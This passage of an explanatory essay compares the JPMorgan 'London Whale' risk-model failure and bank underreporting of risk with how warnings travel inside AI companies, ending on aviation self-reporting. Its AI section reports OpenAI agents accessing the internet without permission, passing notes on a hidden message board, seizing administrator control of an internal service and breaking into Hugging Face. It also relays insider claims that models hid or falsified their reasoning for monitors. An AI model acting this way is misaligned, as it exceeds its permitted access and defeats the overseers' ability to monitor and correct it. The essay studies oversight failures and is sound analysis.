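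That check failed at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank. In January 2012 one of its portfolios exceeded its risk limit. The bank switched to a new model that halved the reported risk, and the portfolio went on to lose at least $6.2 billion. The press called the trader who made its enormous trades the "London Whale".

### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss a portfolio is expected to exceed on only a stated small share of days. Suppose a bank calculates how its current portfolio would have performed on each of the last 100 trading days, and the six worst results are losses of $12 million, $9 million, $7 million, $6 million, $5 million and $4 million. The portfolio would have lost more than $4 million on five of the 100 days, so its 95% VaR is $4 million. Its 99% VaR is $9 million, because it would have lost more than that on only one day.

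VaR doesn't depend on how bad the very worst days are. If the biggest loss had been $120 million instead of $12 million, both figures would be the same. The method also assumes the near future will look like the recent past.

Bank regulators from the main financial centres agree on common standards through the Basel Committee. Under its rules, a bank that uses its own model calculates a 99% VaR for a ten-day period and multiplies it by at least 3, in case the model is wrong. A bank with a VaR of $100 million therefore needs at least $300 million of capital for its trading.

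Regulators also backtest the model by comparing its one-day forecasts with what happened. They count the days in the last 250 on which the bank lost more than its 99% VaR. If the model is accurate, there should be two or three such days, and the multiplier rises if there are more than four.

| Days in 250 with a loss above VaR | Multiplier | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should |
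|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | 4 | under 0.1% | 3% |

The test reliably catches large errors but often misses small ones. A model whose losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should has a 44% chance of avoiding a penalty in a given year. But if daily results follow a bell curve, a bank that reported half its true VaR would have losses above the reported figure on about 30 days a year.

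The test detects understated risk better than the penalty deters it. Suppose a bank's true VaR is $100 million and it reports $75 million. It will probably have about ten bad days, which raises the multiplier to 4, so it will need $300 million of capital, the same as if it had reported honestly. If it reports $50 million, it needs only $200 million, because the multiplier can't go above 4. By the formula alone, a bank that understates its risk by more than a quarter needs less capital than an honest one, even after regulators have caught it. Regulators can also make the bank fix its model or stop using it, and deterrence has to depend mostly on that threat.

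### How a new model ended a limit breach

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank didn't need for other purposes. In 2006 it began trading credit derivatives, which work like insurance on companies' debts. One side pays a regular premium, and the other pays out if the companies default. The bank described the portfolio as protection against a downturn.

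The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), which drew on nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges. JPMorgan's portfolio grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 and reached $157 billion by the end of March 2012. These figures measure the debt the contracts covered, not what the bank could lose. By then the unit had sold so much insurance that the portfolio would have lost money in a downturn.

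In December 2011 the bank told the unit to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones and determines how much capital the bank needs. Javier Martin-Artajo, who supervised the traders, sent the unit's head, Ina Drew, a plan to cut the total by $13 billion. He expected $7 billion of that to come from changing the models and only $2 billion from the more obvious step of selling some of the portfolio.

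The unit also had a $95 million limit on its VaR, and the whole bank had a $125 million limit. Both limits used a one-day 95% VaR, which the bank also reported to investors. On 16 January 2012 the unit exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit as well, for four days. Notices went to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the rest of top management. When the unit's chief risk officer asked his staff how they would end the breach, one of them replied that a new model was almost ready and would reduce the portfolio's VaR from about $96 million to about $70 million.

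On 23 January, risk staff asked Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer, John Hogan, to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. They expected the new model to have solved the problem by then. Both men replied "I approve." Dimon later told Senate investigators that he could normally make such a decision in seconds, relying on his risk team.

The bank approved the new model on 30 January and backdated it to 27 January. The new model cut the unit's VaR for that day from $132 million to $66 million, so the unit went from $37 million over its usual limit to $29 million under it without selling anything.

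A lower limit would have left less room for extra risk under the new model. Someone at the bank recommended cutting it to $70 million, but it stayed at $95 million. Drew explained that "everything can't happen at once." Bruno Iksil, the head trader, wrote in March that he had not been able to build the position he wanted in January because he had to reduce VaR. He built it after the model changed. By 6 April the old model would have given a VaR of $192 million, about twice the limit, while the new one gave $68 million.

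### The spreadsheet error

Patrick Hagan, the mathematician who wrote the new model, worked with the traders and had never built a VaR model. He wrote it in about two months and said he felt rushed. JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months and studied any differences. This time, according to the bank's own task force, the reviewers in the bank's risk division didn't compare the two sets of results. They found operational problems and told the traders' unit to fix them, but nobody set a deadline, and the unit never finished.

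Hagan asked for an automated database but didn't get the money for it, so he typed data into spreadsheets by hand, often for hours a day. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the task force's description of staff copying and pasting numbers between spreadsheets.

One formula in the spreadsheet calculated how much certain rates had changed from day to day. It should have divided each change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average, so every result was half what it should have been. For a rate that moved from 2.0 to 2.2, the formula would give 4.8% (0.2 divided by 4.2) instead of 9.5% (0.2 divided by 2.1). Volatility is the typical size of such changes, and VaR rises and falls with it. If every number in the model had gone through that formula, a VaR of $100 million would have come out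 as $50 million.

The task force concluded that the error "likely had the effect of muting volatility by a factor of two" and lowered the VaR, but it couldn't establish by how much. Other faults also lowered the VaR, including one in a component that the reviewers had never tested. A comparison with the old model would have shown that something had halved the result, even if nobody had found the faulty formula.

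### The warnings from other measures

The unit exceeded its limits on all five measures of risk between January and March. From January to April it went over a limit or an advisory level more than 330 times. One measure tracked how much the portfolio would lose from a tiny change in the price of credit insurance. The unit was 100% over its limit on this measure in January, 270% over in early February and more than 1,000% over by mid-April.

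The most alarming figure came from the Comprehensive Risk Measure, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets. JPMorgan staff outside the unit ran the model that calculated it. The result was about $2 billion on 4 January and $3.2 billion on 18 January. Technical problems then stopped the calculation for five weeks. The next result, for 22 February, was $6.3 billion, almost exactly what the portfolio eventually lost.

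The unit received that figure on 2 March. Peter Weiland, its senior market risk officer, wrote that the numbers "look like garbage", and later said he meant they were unreliable. The bank's head of model risk replied that his model hadn't changed, and that the increase came from $33 billion of new positions. Martin-Artajo disputed this and questioned the model. During March the traders bought another $40 billion of the same kind of position.

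Weiland told the investigators that his job was to describe the portfolio's risks, not to challenge the traders' decisions. He thought it was up to Drew, who was also responsible for the unit's profits, to enforce the limits.

Hagan then tried to reduce the Comprehensive Risk Measure by sorting trades into whichever category would produce the lowest total. After he emailed the idea, two colleagues phoned to tell him not to write such things down. The bank eventually let him choose the initial categories, provided the trades stayed in them.

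### Why the daily results didn't expose the model

If daily results follow a bell curve, a bank whose 95% VaR is half what it should be will lose more than its VaR on about one day in five instead of one in 20. The new model was in use for about 45 trading days before the end of March, so counting those days might have exposed the error, but the traders who stood to lose from a high VaR also supplied the daily loss figures.

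Dealers in credit derivatives offer to buy at one price and sell at a higher one, and the unit had normally valued its positions at the midpoint. In late January it began choosing prices within that range that made its losses look smaller. A junior trader tracked the difference in a private spreadsheet. By 16 March the unit had reported losses of $161 million for the year, but at midpoint prices the portfolio had lost $593 million. A week later Iksil estimated that the portfolio had lost $600 million at midpoint prices, or $300 million at the most favourable ones, and the unit reported a loss of $12 million for the day.

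Drew ordered the traders to stop on 23 March. On 30 March, the last trading day of the quarter, the unit reported a one-day loss of $319 million. Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* reports that Drew called one day's loss an "eight standard deviation event", which should happen once in several trillion years. It is much more likely that the model was wrong.

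The firms on the other side of the trades used independent prices and disputed the unit's valuations. At the peak of the disputes, they wanted $690 million more in collateral. JPMorgan's own investment bank also valued the contracts differently from the unit. In May JPMorgan made the unit use the investment bank's method, and the disputes ended in the other firms' favour.

So backtesting works only if someone other than the traders measures the results, and if results arrive often. Under the Basel rules, banks must estimate loan losses so bad that they should occur about once in a thousand years, but no bank has a thousand years of records. A bank that suffers such a loss may fail before regulators can penalise it for the bad forecast.

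AI developers have the same difficulty with their biggest risks, but outsiders could check their predictions about smaller, more common failures. Before release, a developer could estimate how many times in a million tasks its model will go beyond its instructions, and an outsider with access to the usage records could compare that estimate with the actual number. If the developer kept underestimating small failures, outsiders would have good reason to distrust its estimates of large ones.

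### Error or manipulation

On 10 May 2012, JPMorgan reported $2 billion of losses, dropped the new model and restated the unit's VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. It did not tell investors that the lower figure came from a faulty model. The SEC, the American securities regulator, noted in a later order that the bank had also declared its disclosure controls effective in its quarterly report that day. In July, the bank restated its first-quarter results to add $660 million of losses. The loss reached $4.4 billion by the end of June and at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year. In September 2013, American and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million, or roughly 15% of the portfolio's losses.

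The bank mostly blamed error. Michael Cavanagh, the executive who led its task force, cited "sloppy implementation" and calculation mistakes, according to International Business Times' *JP Morgan Earnings*. Good evidence supports this explanation. The bank said it had been planning a new model for more than a year, partly to prepare for new international rules. Hagan had described the method as one that would raise VaR, and he said he was very surprised when investigators told him it had halved the figure on its first day.

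The traders also had a reasonable complaint about the old model. Hagan pointed out that losses should have exceeded the bank's VaR on about one day in 20 but had not done so once in the previous year. If the days were independent and the model accurate, the chance of that would be less than one in 300,000. The old model did seem to overstate risk in ordinary markets, and an honest risk manager could have wanted to replace it.

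The Senate investigators concluded that the unit had manipulated its models. Their evidence included the December plan to cut risk-weighted assets by changing models, and an email of 8 March in which Martin-Artajo wrote that the unit's action on VaR had been "to challenge the current methodology and have the model changed." In January he had told Hagan to "keep the pressure on" the staff reviewing the new model. The task force accepted that this pressure may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws. An expert at the bank's regulator told the investigators it was "no coincidence" that the new model arrived just as the traders were buying more.

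Both readings are probably partly right. Nobody has shown that anyone planted the spreadsheet error. But nobody asked why the VaR fell by half overnight, whereas when the Comprehensive Risk Measure rose, the unit called it garbage within hours and demanded an explanation. A mistake that raised the reported risk would almost certainly have been caught before May. If people look hard for mistakes only in the results they dislike, the mistakes that remain will mostly be in their favour, even if every mistake was honest.

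The investigation of the losses also began inside the bank. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called it an "inside job" because the task force's report said its view of Dimon was consistent with his own conclusions about himself. That was a bad sign, though the task force did find some fault with him. According to the trade magazine CFO, it found that he "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told". The Senate investigators relied heavily on the bank's review, but they also published the emails that made it look much worse.

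### What the regulator knew

JPMorgan's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), received the bank's routine reports of the limit breaches as they happened. It also received emails warning that the new model would cut the unit's VaR by 44%. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no sign that anyone at the OCC asked about either.

JPMorgan never told its regulator, the OCC, that the portfolio had grown more than tenfold in 2011, and in January 2012 the bank said it planned to shrink the portfolio. In February and March it left the unit's performance data out of its standard reports, and the OCC didn't notice. The OCC learned about the trades from the newspapers on 6 April. It asked questions, accepted the bank's reassurances and considered the matter closed by the end of the month. It reopened the matter in May, a few days before the bank announced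 the losses.

The approval rules were also easy to avoid, because banks needed the OCC's permission for models used to calculate their capital requirements but not for models used only to manage risk. The subcommittee concluded that JPMorgan should have sought approval for the new model, and the OCC later found that several of the bank's VaR models lacked the required approval.

Some of the OCC's failures came from not acting on information it already had. It knew the number of breaches, the date of the model change and the expected fall in VaR, and it could have stopped the losses by asking the bank to explain one email. Similarly, the FDA had the full count of Vioxx heart attacks long before it changed the drug's label. Requiring companies to report danger signals achieves little unless someone is required to respond, and in 2012 nobody at the OCC was required to act on a breached limit.

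### Do other banks understate their risk?

Behn, Haselmann and Vig used detailed records of individual German loans to test whether banks in general understate their risk, which one scandal can't show. In 2007 Germany introduced rules that let banks use their own estimates of the chance that a borrower would default. Banks switched their loans over in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the old and new rules.

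An early version of *The limits of model-based regulation*, by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, found that the banks' estimates of default rates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, or five to ten defaults per 1,000 loans. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often and lost more money, yet they required less capital. Banks also charged higher interest on them. The higher interest is the most damaging result, because it suggests that the staff who priced the loans knew the risks were greater than the models estimated.

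The published version of *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that banks with more to gain from underreporting did more of it. Honest modelling errors wouldn't normally show that pattern. The study can't separate deliberate cheating from the kind of one-sided checking that happened at JPMorgan, but the effect on capital is the same. The main limitation is that the findings cover one country's banks during and after a financial crisis, when defaults may have exceeded anybody's forecast. That would explain why the estimates were too low on average, but not why the gap was larger where banks had more to gain.

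In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied large American loans that several banks had made together. This let them compare different banks' risk estimates for the same borrower. Banks with less capital, which had more reason to want a low capital requirement, reported lower risk. The gap was larger for loans that were big, risky or hard for outsiders to judge. Weaker banks may also have worse models, but bad models alone should produce overestimates as well as underestimates.

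In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng counted how often banks' trading losses exceeded the VaR the banks had reported. Banks had many more days with such losses in the quarter after their capital fell. The effect was stronger in banks with large trading businesses and when the whole financial system was in trouble. A sudden rise in market volatility would also cause more losses above VaR, since the models rely on past data. But the researchers also used a jump in the Basel penalties, which changes how much a bank gains by underreporting, and the results supported the idea that banks were trying to save capital.

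These studies covered different countries and kinds of lending and used different methods, and all found that banks understate risk more when they gain more by doing so. Their agreement is stronger evidence than any one study. It also means that banks' own risk estimates are least reliable when a bank is weak, which is when regulators most need accurate ones.

Researchers could do this work because thousands of loans default and banks record profits or losses every day. Nobody can yet do the same for AI developers. The closest equivalent to Plosser and Santos's method would be to have several companies test the same models, then check whether each judges its own more leniently.

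### Expected shortfall, desk tests and floors

The Basel Committee has since rewritten its trading rules, replacing VaR with expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst days. A bank can no longer hide a small chance of an enormous loss just beyond the VaR cut-off. In the earlier example, the five worst losses average $7.8 million. If the biggest loss is $120 million instead of $12 million, the average rises to $29.4 million, while the 95% VaR stays at $4 million.

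Expected shortfall would probably not have prevented JPMorgan's losses. The bank's standard method already averaged the worst 33 of the 264 most recent trading days, which gives roughly a 95% VaR, and such an average is still too low if a spreadsheet has halved every change in the data.

The new tests for individual trading desks address the problem more directly. Under the old rules, a bank could pass its backtest even if one desk's model was badly wrong, because profits elsewhere hid the desk's losses. Now each desk has to pass on its own. If a desk loses more than its 99% VaR on more than 12 days in a year, it has to use the regulators' standard formula instead of its own model. The bank must also show that the model can account for the desk's actual gains and losses. These tests still rely on honest prices, so traders who set the prices of their own positions could pass them.

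Under the simplest reform, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give, even if its own models give a lower figure. If the standard formulas give $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. A bank can still gain by understating its risk, but only down to this floor, so it has less reason to pressure the people who check its models.

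AI has no such floor, since developers set and rewrite their own thresholds. A regulator could create one by requiring a minimum level of security for every model above a certain size, whatever the developer's tests found. But a model's size is a cruder guide to its danger than the standard formulas are to a bank's risk.

More than a decade after the London Whale, governments are still introducing the reforms. The European Union's floor started at 50% in 2025 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. The EU postponed the new trading rules to January 2027. Britain chose the same month, but gave banks an extra year before the new rules on internal trading models apply. Canada stopped raising its floor at 67.5%. In the United States, large banks already have to calculate their capital in two ways and meet the stricter requirement, but regulators began redrafting a tougher 2023 proposal after banks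 fought it.

Governments worry that strict rules will put their own banks at a disadvantage. In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) describe national regulators weighing financial stability against the competitiveness of domestic banks. AI companies make the same argument for weakening their safety commitments, so moving the decision from companies to governments doesn't remove competitive pressure.

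### The case for keeping internal models

Given this record, regulators could stop using banks' own models. Behn and colleagues think simpler, more transparent rules would do more for stability than making the model-based rules more complicated. One such rule is the leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total assets, however risky they are, so a bank can't lower the requirement by changing the formulas in its risk model.

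But a capital rule that ignores risk encourages banks to take more of it. If a safe loan and a risky one require the same capital, a bank will prefer the risky one when it pays more interest. Standard risk-based formulas reduce this problem, but they sort loans and trades into broad groups, and a bank can look for the riskiest items in each group. If every bank uses the same formula, they may also all sell the same assets at once when the formula starts to count those assets as riskier.

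Banks also learn something by building models. If regulators used every result to restrict a bank, the bank would have less reason to build a good model, just as a disclosure law can discourage a company from testing its product. The most accurate warning about the London Whale came from an internal model, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, which JPMorgan's own staff ran. It estimated a potential loss of $6.3 billion while there was still time to avoid the purchases in the second half of March, but the bank believed a less accurate model.

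The two models differed most in who controlled them. The bank's central risk staff ran the Comprehensive Risk Measure and defended it when the traders complained. Hagan ran the VaR model and reported to the people whose risk it measured. This is a reason to keep internal models but take control of them away from the people they constrain, with a floor in case that fails. Behn and colleagues add that banks get away with less when there is more distance between them and their supervisors.

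## How warnings move inside an AI company

Warnings inside an AI company can fail to reach anyone willing and able to act on them. The same thing happened at JPMorgan, where the most accurate warning about the London Whale went to the unit making the trades, which called it garbage. The best-documented example at an AI company is from OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later published a technical report with the dates of the warnings it had received.

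### Six weeks of warnings

Around 26 May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents accessing the internet without permission. It also saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whom the team told. Whoever had the power to stop the work either didn't hear about this or didn't act on it.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted security staff to suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. The staff on call traced it to agents taking a test of hacking ability and found that these agents were also using the message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

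On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The next day, staff investigating the outage found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, so they shut it down and cancelled the agents' credentials. They were able to stop things when they saw a need, but they treated the problem as a security hole and patched it. According to OpenAI, the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that time. The on-call staff had known about the message board for eight days, and the first team for almost six weeks. Cyber evaluations restarted on 7 July, and OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart.

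Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, nobody at OpenAI seems to have suspected the company's own models. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert. Staff following it up on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in only then, a week after it had ended.

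OpenAI concluded that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The delay is partly excusable. The test asks models to hack things, so a security alert during the test looks less worrying than the same alert elsewhere. Models also cheat on tests often enough that staff may have thought they were seeing more of the same. These excuses are weakest for the restart on 7 July, because by then the responders knew that agents had taken control of an internal system. The obvious next question was whether anyone had seen these agents misbehave before, which two groups at OpenAI could have answered.

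OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have helped, but OpenAI staff had noticed the problem weeks earlier without it. The company had more trouble passing on and interpreting their observations than detecting the problem.

The new rules for responding to alerts are therefore more promising than the new monitoring. If the staff who receive a severe alert can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, the staff on call needed a reason to stop the test, whereas under the new rule they would have had to show that the alert was false to keep the test running. The alert was true, so the test would have stopped two weeks before the breach, provided someone had rated the alert as severe. OpenAI also promised to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems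 or approve a restart, which suggests that this was unclear in July. Frequent false alarms could still undermine the rule, because staff who keep pausing work unnecessarily will be tempted to call alerts false too soon.

### The break-up of the Preparedness team

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team at the end of July, days after the company connected its models to the break-in. OpenAI denies breaking up the team, but nobody disputes that senior staff in separate teams now handle biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI told TNW, in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), that its research leaders for these areas and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The company, which was preparing for a stock-market listing at the time, called the change streamlining.

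There is a reasonable case for the change. Specialists who sit with the engineers hear about problems sooner, and warnings sent to a central safety team can be filed and forgotten. OpenAI also restricted work on Astra about a week later, so it could still act on a danger signal without the old structure.

But the warnings before the Hugging Face breach failed because different groups each knew something and nobody put it together. OpenAI drew the same lesson in August, writing that recognising this kind of behaviour can take expertise from several specialist teams, and it promised to centralise its response to incidents. Within about a month, OpenAI spread out the work of assessing catastrophic risks and began centralising its response to incidents. Jain may be able to coordinate the two, though that is a large job for one person. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five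 months, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

### What speaking out can cost

Leaders sometimes understand a warning and disagree with it. An employee who still thinks the leaders are wrong can drop the matter, resign or tell someone outside the company, but the company can make resigning or telling an outsider expensive.

In 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company's approach to safety, refused to sign. After journalists published the terms that May, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company dropped the terms and released former staff from them. Even if OpenAI never carried out the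 threat, it could have silenced people, because departing staff had no way to know that the company wouldn't act on it.

The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers of AI involve nothing illegal. They asked companies to give up agreements that ban criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish staff who published confidential information after other routes had failed. Companies were unlikely to agree to this last request, since it would let each employee decide when the other routes had failed. It would be much less necessary if staff could lawfully report secrets to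 an official. California has since given some AI staff legal protection when they report catastrophic risks.

Employees' shares discourage warnings even when nobody threatens them. Suppose an employee owns $2 million of shares and will receive another $2 million in shares if she stays for three more years. If her warning delays a model and lowers the company's value by 1%, she loses $40,000. If the company dismisses her or she resigns in protest, she loses $2 million. Her shares therefore give her much more reason to fear losing her job than to fear a delay.

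### The three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story syndicated in Hindustan Times.

The three had been warning colleagues that OpenAI could lose a way of catching misbehaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers reading it can sometimes see that a model is planning to cheat. Some new designs would let models reason for longer while writing down less. Balesni helped write a proposal that companies should agree to avoid designs that hide the reasoning, and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Unlike the warnings in May and June, this one reached the company's leaders easily. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree that the industry must preserve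 its ability to monitor models.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. About a week later, the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt had been working with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for it. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

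OpenAI has described the offence in several ways. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the company first told AFP the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". In a 9 October statement, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints, it added that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. Later it referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI insists that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It has not said publicly what any of the three did, except that Signal was not an approved app and was not the only reason for the dismissals.

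The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never got a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes the reason Wang says she was given harder to understand.

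Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this on the public evidence. OpenAI is entitled to protect its designs and may have legal reasons to keep the details private. It had also tolerated a lot of open criticism. Korbak wrote in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. But OpenAI dismissed him less than three weeks after that post. In April 2024 it had fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thinks this record makes it reasonable to doubt the company until it shows otherwise, though he accepts that it may have had good reasons.

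The dismissals discourage warnings, whoever is right in the dispute. Staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong will avoid anything that looks similar, including frank conversations with assessors the company invited in. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, but some staff probably do feel that way.

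OpenAI could have limited this damage without publishing secrets. It could have given each researcher a written reason and asked someone independent to check the evidence. It could also tell the remaining staff exactly which contacts with outside safety organisations it allows. The three asked for such rules in a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

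### Two kinds of public warning

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. Outsiders knew OpenAI's safety work largely through documents he had worked on. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* summarises his criticism of the culture. He argues that releasing models, finding problems and then strengthening the safeguards makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures are getting bigger as models improve. He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Robinson says that in three and a half years he never, as far as he knows, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

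An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" defended the company's approach, arguing that if models are now too dangerous to scale up much further, companies will have learned this by releasing them step by step. Companies do learn about many ordinary faults this way, because only users find them. But the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release, so OpenAI didn't learn about that danger from its customers. This also weakens Robinson's use of the break-in as an example of what goes wrong with releases, although it supports his broader view that trial and error has become too dangerous.

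OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was working to keep its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. He also listed improvements to security, outside evaluation and monitoring. He did not explain why the company hadn't hired people from industries with decades of experience in preventing accidents. Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, called this part of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct".

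Robinson put his name and record behind his warning, but he described a way of working and disclosed no secret finding about a particular model. On 24 November, other employees stayed anonymous but described problems with unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. According to them, these models had become difficult or impossible to control in some tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

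The number of sources makes it hard to dismiss this as one unhappy person's view, and in the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied that staff were worried. But the sources gave no model names, test results or dates, so readers can't tell how many tests went wrong or how badly, and an outside expert couldn't check the claims. With most warnings from staff, confidentiality means that the public hears how frightened they are but not the evidence that frightened them, and a company can reply with a general list of safety measures.

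Some of Mills' sources favoured keeping the strongest models inside the companies. That would stop criminals from getting access to them as customers, but would do little about a model that misbehaves during testing. Anthropic's spokesperson made the same point, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Keeping a model internal also means fewer people see what it does. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. If each person who sees an alarming result has a 5% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one of them does is 64% when 20 people see it and 23% when five do. The real drop is probably larger, because people in a group of five know that a leak would be much easier to trace.

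### What staff pressure has achieved

Staff have been most successful at changing the rules for how companies treat them. OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism within weeks of the ban becoming public. It gave up little by doing so, since enforcing the ban would have made the company look terrible.

They have also influenced what company leaders say. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face break-in in August, and Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, found them so alarming that he resigned days later with a public warning. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and then Altman endorsed slowing the most advanced AI research. The break-in itself would have pushed them that way too, so Coxon's warning was not the only influence. But METR's inquiry had depended partly on people inside OpenAI. Korbak handled the technical contact and, by his account, complained that METR wouldn't get enough access.

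Wang was one of 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the American government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10% of the staff at the leading companies. Even if she is right, about nine in ten didn't sign, and many of those may have been afraid to or disagreed. The signers could have petitioned their own employers but asked the government instead, presumably because they agreed with the executives who say that no company can slow down alone.

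Models that a developer held back because its staff objected are much harder to find. Companies have delayed or cancelled several models in 2026, but they have generally attributed those decisions to test results and incidents. Staff may well have influenced how managers read the results. A company is unlikely to announce that pressure from its employees forced a decision, so outsiders could easily miss cases where staff objections succeeded.

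After Mills' story came out, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*. A congressional hearing could ask for the model names, test results and dates that the anonymous sources left out, but the employees would still have to decide whether to risk their jobs by answering.

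## Self-reporting and delegated safety approval in aviation

American pilots who admit a mistake usually risk much less than AI company employees who talk to outsiders. Pilots can report the mistake to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, relies on this system and three others in which people in the industry report on themselves or approve their employer's work.

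| Arrangement | Who reports | Who receives the report | What the reporter gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics | NASA | Confidentiality, and usually no fine or suspension |
| Aviation Safety Action Program | An airline's employees | A committee of the airline, the union and the FAA | Correction instead of punishment |
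| Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program | Airlines and other firms | The FAA | No civil penalty |
| Delegated certification | A manufacturer's employees, acting for the FAA | The FAA | Quicker approvals for the manufacturer |

### Why pilots write to NASA

In October 1974, a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United shared the information only within the company. AOPA, an association of private pilots and aircraft owners, says United did report the incident, but the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information.

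The FAA started a reporting programme the following May. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA brought in NASA within a year because it realised that people wouldn't trust a programme run by the agency that punishes them.

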